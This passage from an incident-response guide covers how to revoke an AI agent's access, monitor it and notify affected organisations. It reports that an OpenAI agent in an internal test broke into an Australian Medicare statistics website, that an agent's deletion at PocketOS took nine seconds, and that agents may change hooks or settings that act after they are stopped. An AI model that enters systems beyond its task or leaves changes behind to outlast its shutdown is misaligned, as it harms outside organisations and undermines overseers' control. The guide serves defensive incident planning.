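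OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* notes that stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions. OpenAI's monitor runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may finish before the monitor identifies it. OpenAI tells developers to preserve the tool calls and other records, compare what the agent did with the intended work, and not retry the blocked task automatically. A team should save those records before wiping the machine. It should also search the project for hooks, scripts or settings that the agent changed, since these could take effect after the agent has been stopped.

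No person could have revoked PocketOS's token in the nine seconds the deletion took. Fast revocation limits further damage, so it helps most when an agent or a thief is working through many systems over hours or days.

A timed drill shows how long all this takes. Someone starts a harmless task with the agent's usual kinds of credentials, triggers an alert without warning and starts a clock. The person on call then has to revoke everything without help from the agent's owner, who may be on holiday when a real incident happens. An invented first attempt might go like this:

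| Step | Time after the alert | Cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the alert | 5 minutes | It went to a busy shared channel |
| The last session stops | 9 minutes | The person on call had to find the right control panel |
| The last token stops working | 24 minutes | One service accepted a 15-minute token until it expired |
| The last secret is replaced | 3 hours | Nobody knew which nightly job used the registry key |

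A step is complete only when the service rejects the old credential, so the tester has to try each one, even after seeing a "token revoked" message. The drill also tests whether the team has a full list of what to revoke. In the 1Password survey, a third of IT and security staff said they had no idea how many agents or other non-human accounts their company used.

### Telling the people affected

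Withdrawing an agent's access doesn't help an outside organisation whose systems it has already entered. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was researching medical spending in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

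| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the flaw that the agent had used | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |

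The agent read aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The delay was more serious than it would seem from the stolen data alone, because the flaw allowed anyone to run instructions on the server without a password. For at least 29 days, OpenAI had a record of the breach while Services Australia didn't know about the flaw and so couldn't fix it.

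OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since the incident came to light in a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. But a first notice doesn't have to be complete. OpenAI's email offered a briefing and further evidence, and the company could have made that offer in August. It later apologised and said it should have handled its response better, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*.

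OpenAI caused a further delay by sending its notice to a mailbox for tips from the public. Staff checked the mailbox once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone read the message. Services Australia then took several more days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw and tell the rest of the government.

An operator can avoid much of this by deciding on the procedure before an incident. The agent's owner should keep a security contact for each outside service the agent is meant to use, and know which national cyber agency to call about any other. The deadline for a first notice should run from the first credible evidence, not from the end of the investigation. Whoever sends the notice should phone as well as write, and keep trying until a person confirms receipt. They should report what the agent reached, when, through what weakness and whether its access has ended, and mark anything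 still uncertain.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was then voluntary, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 to make reporting mandatory.
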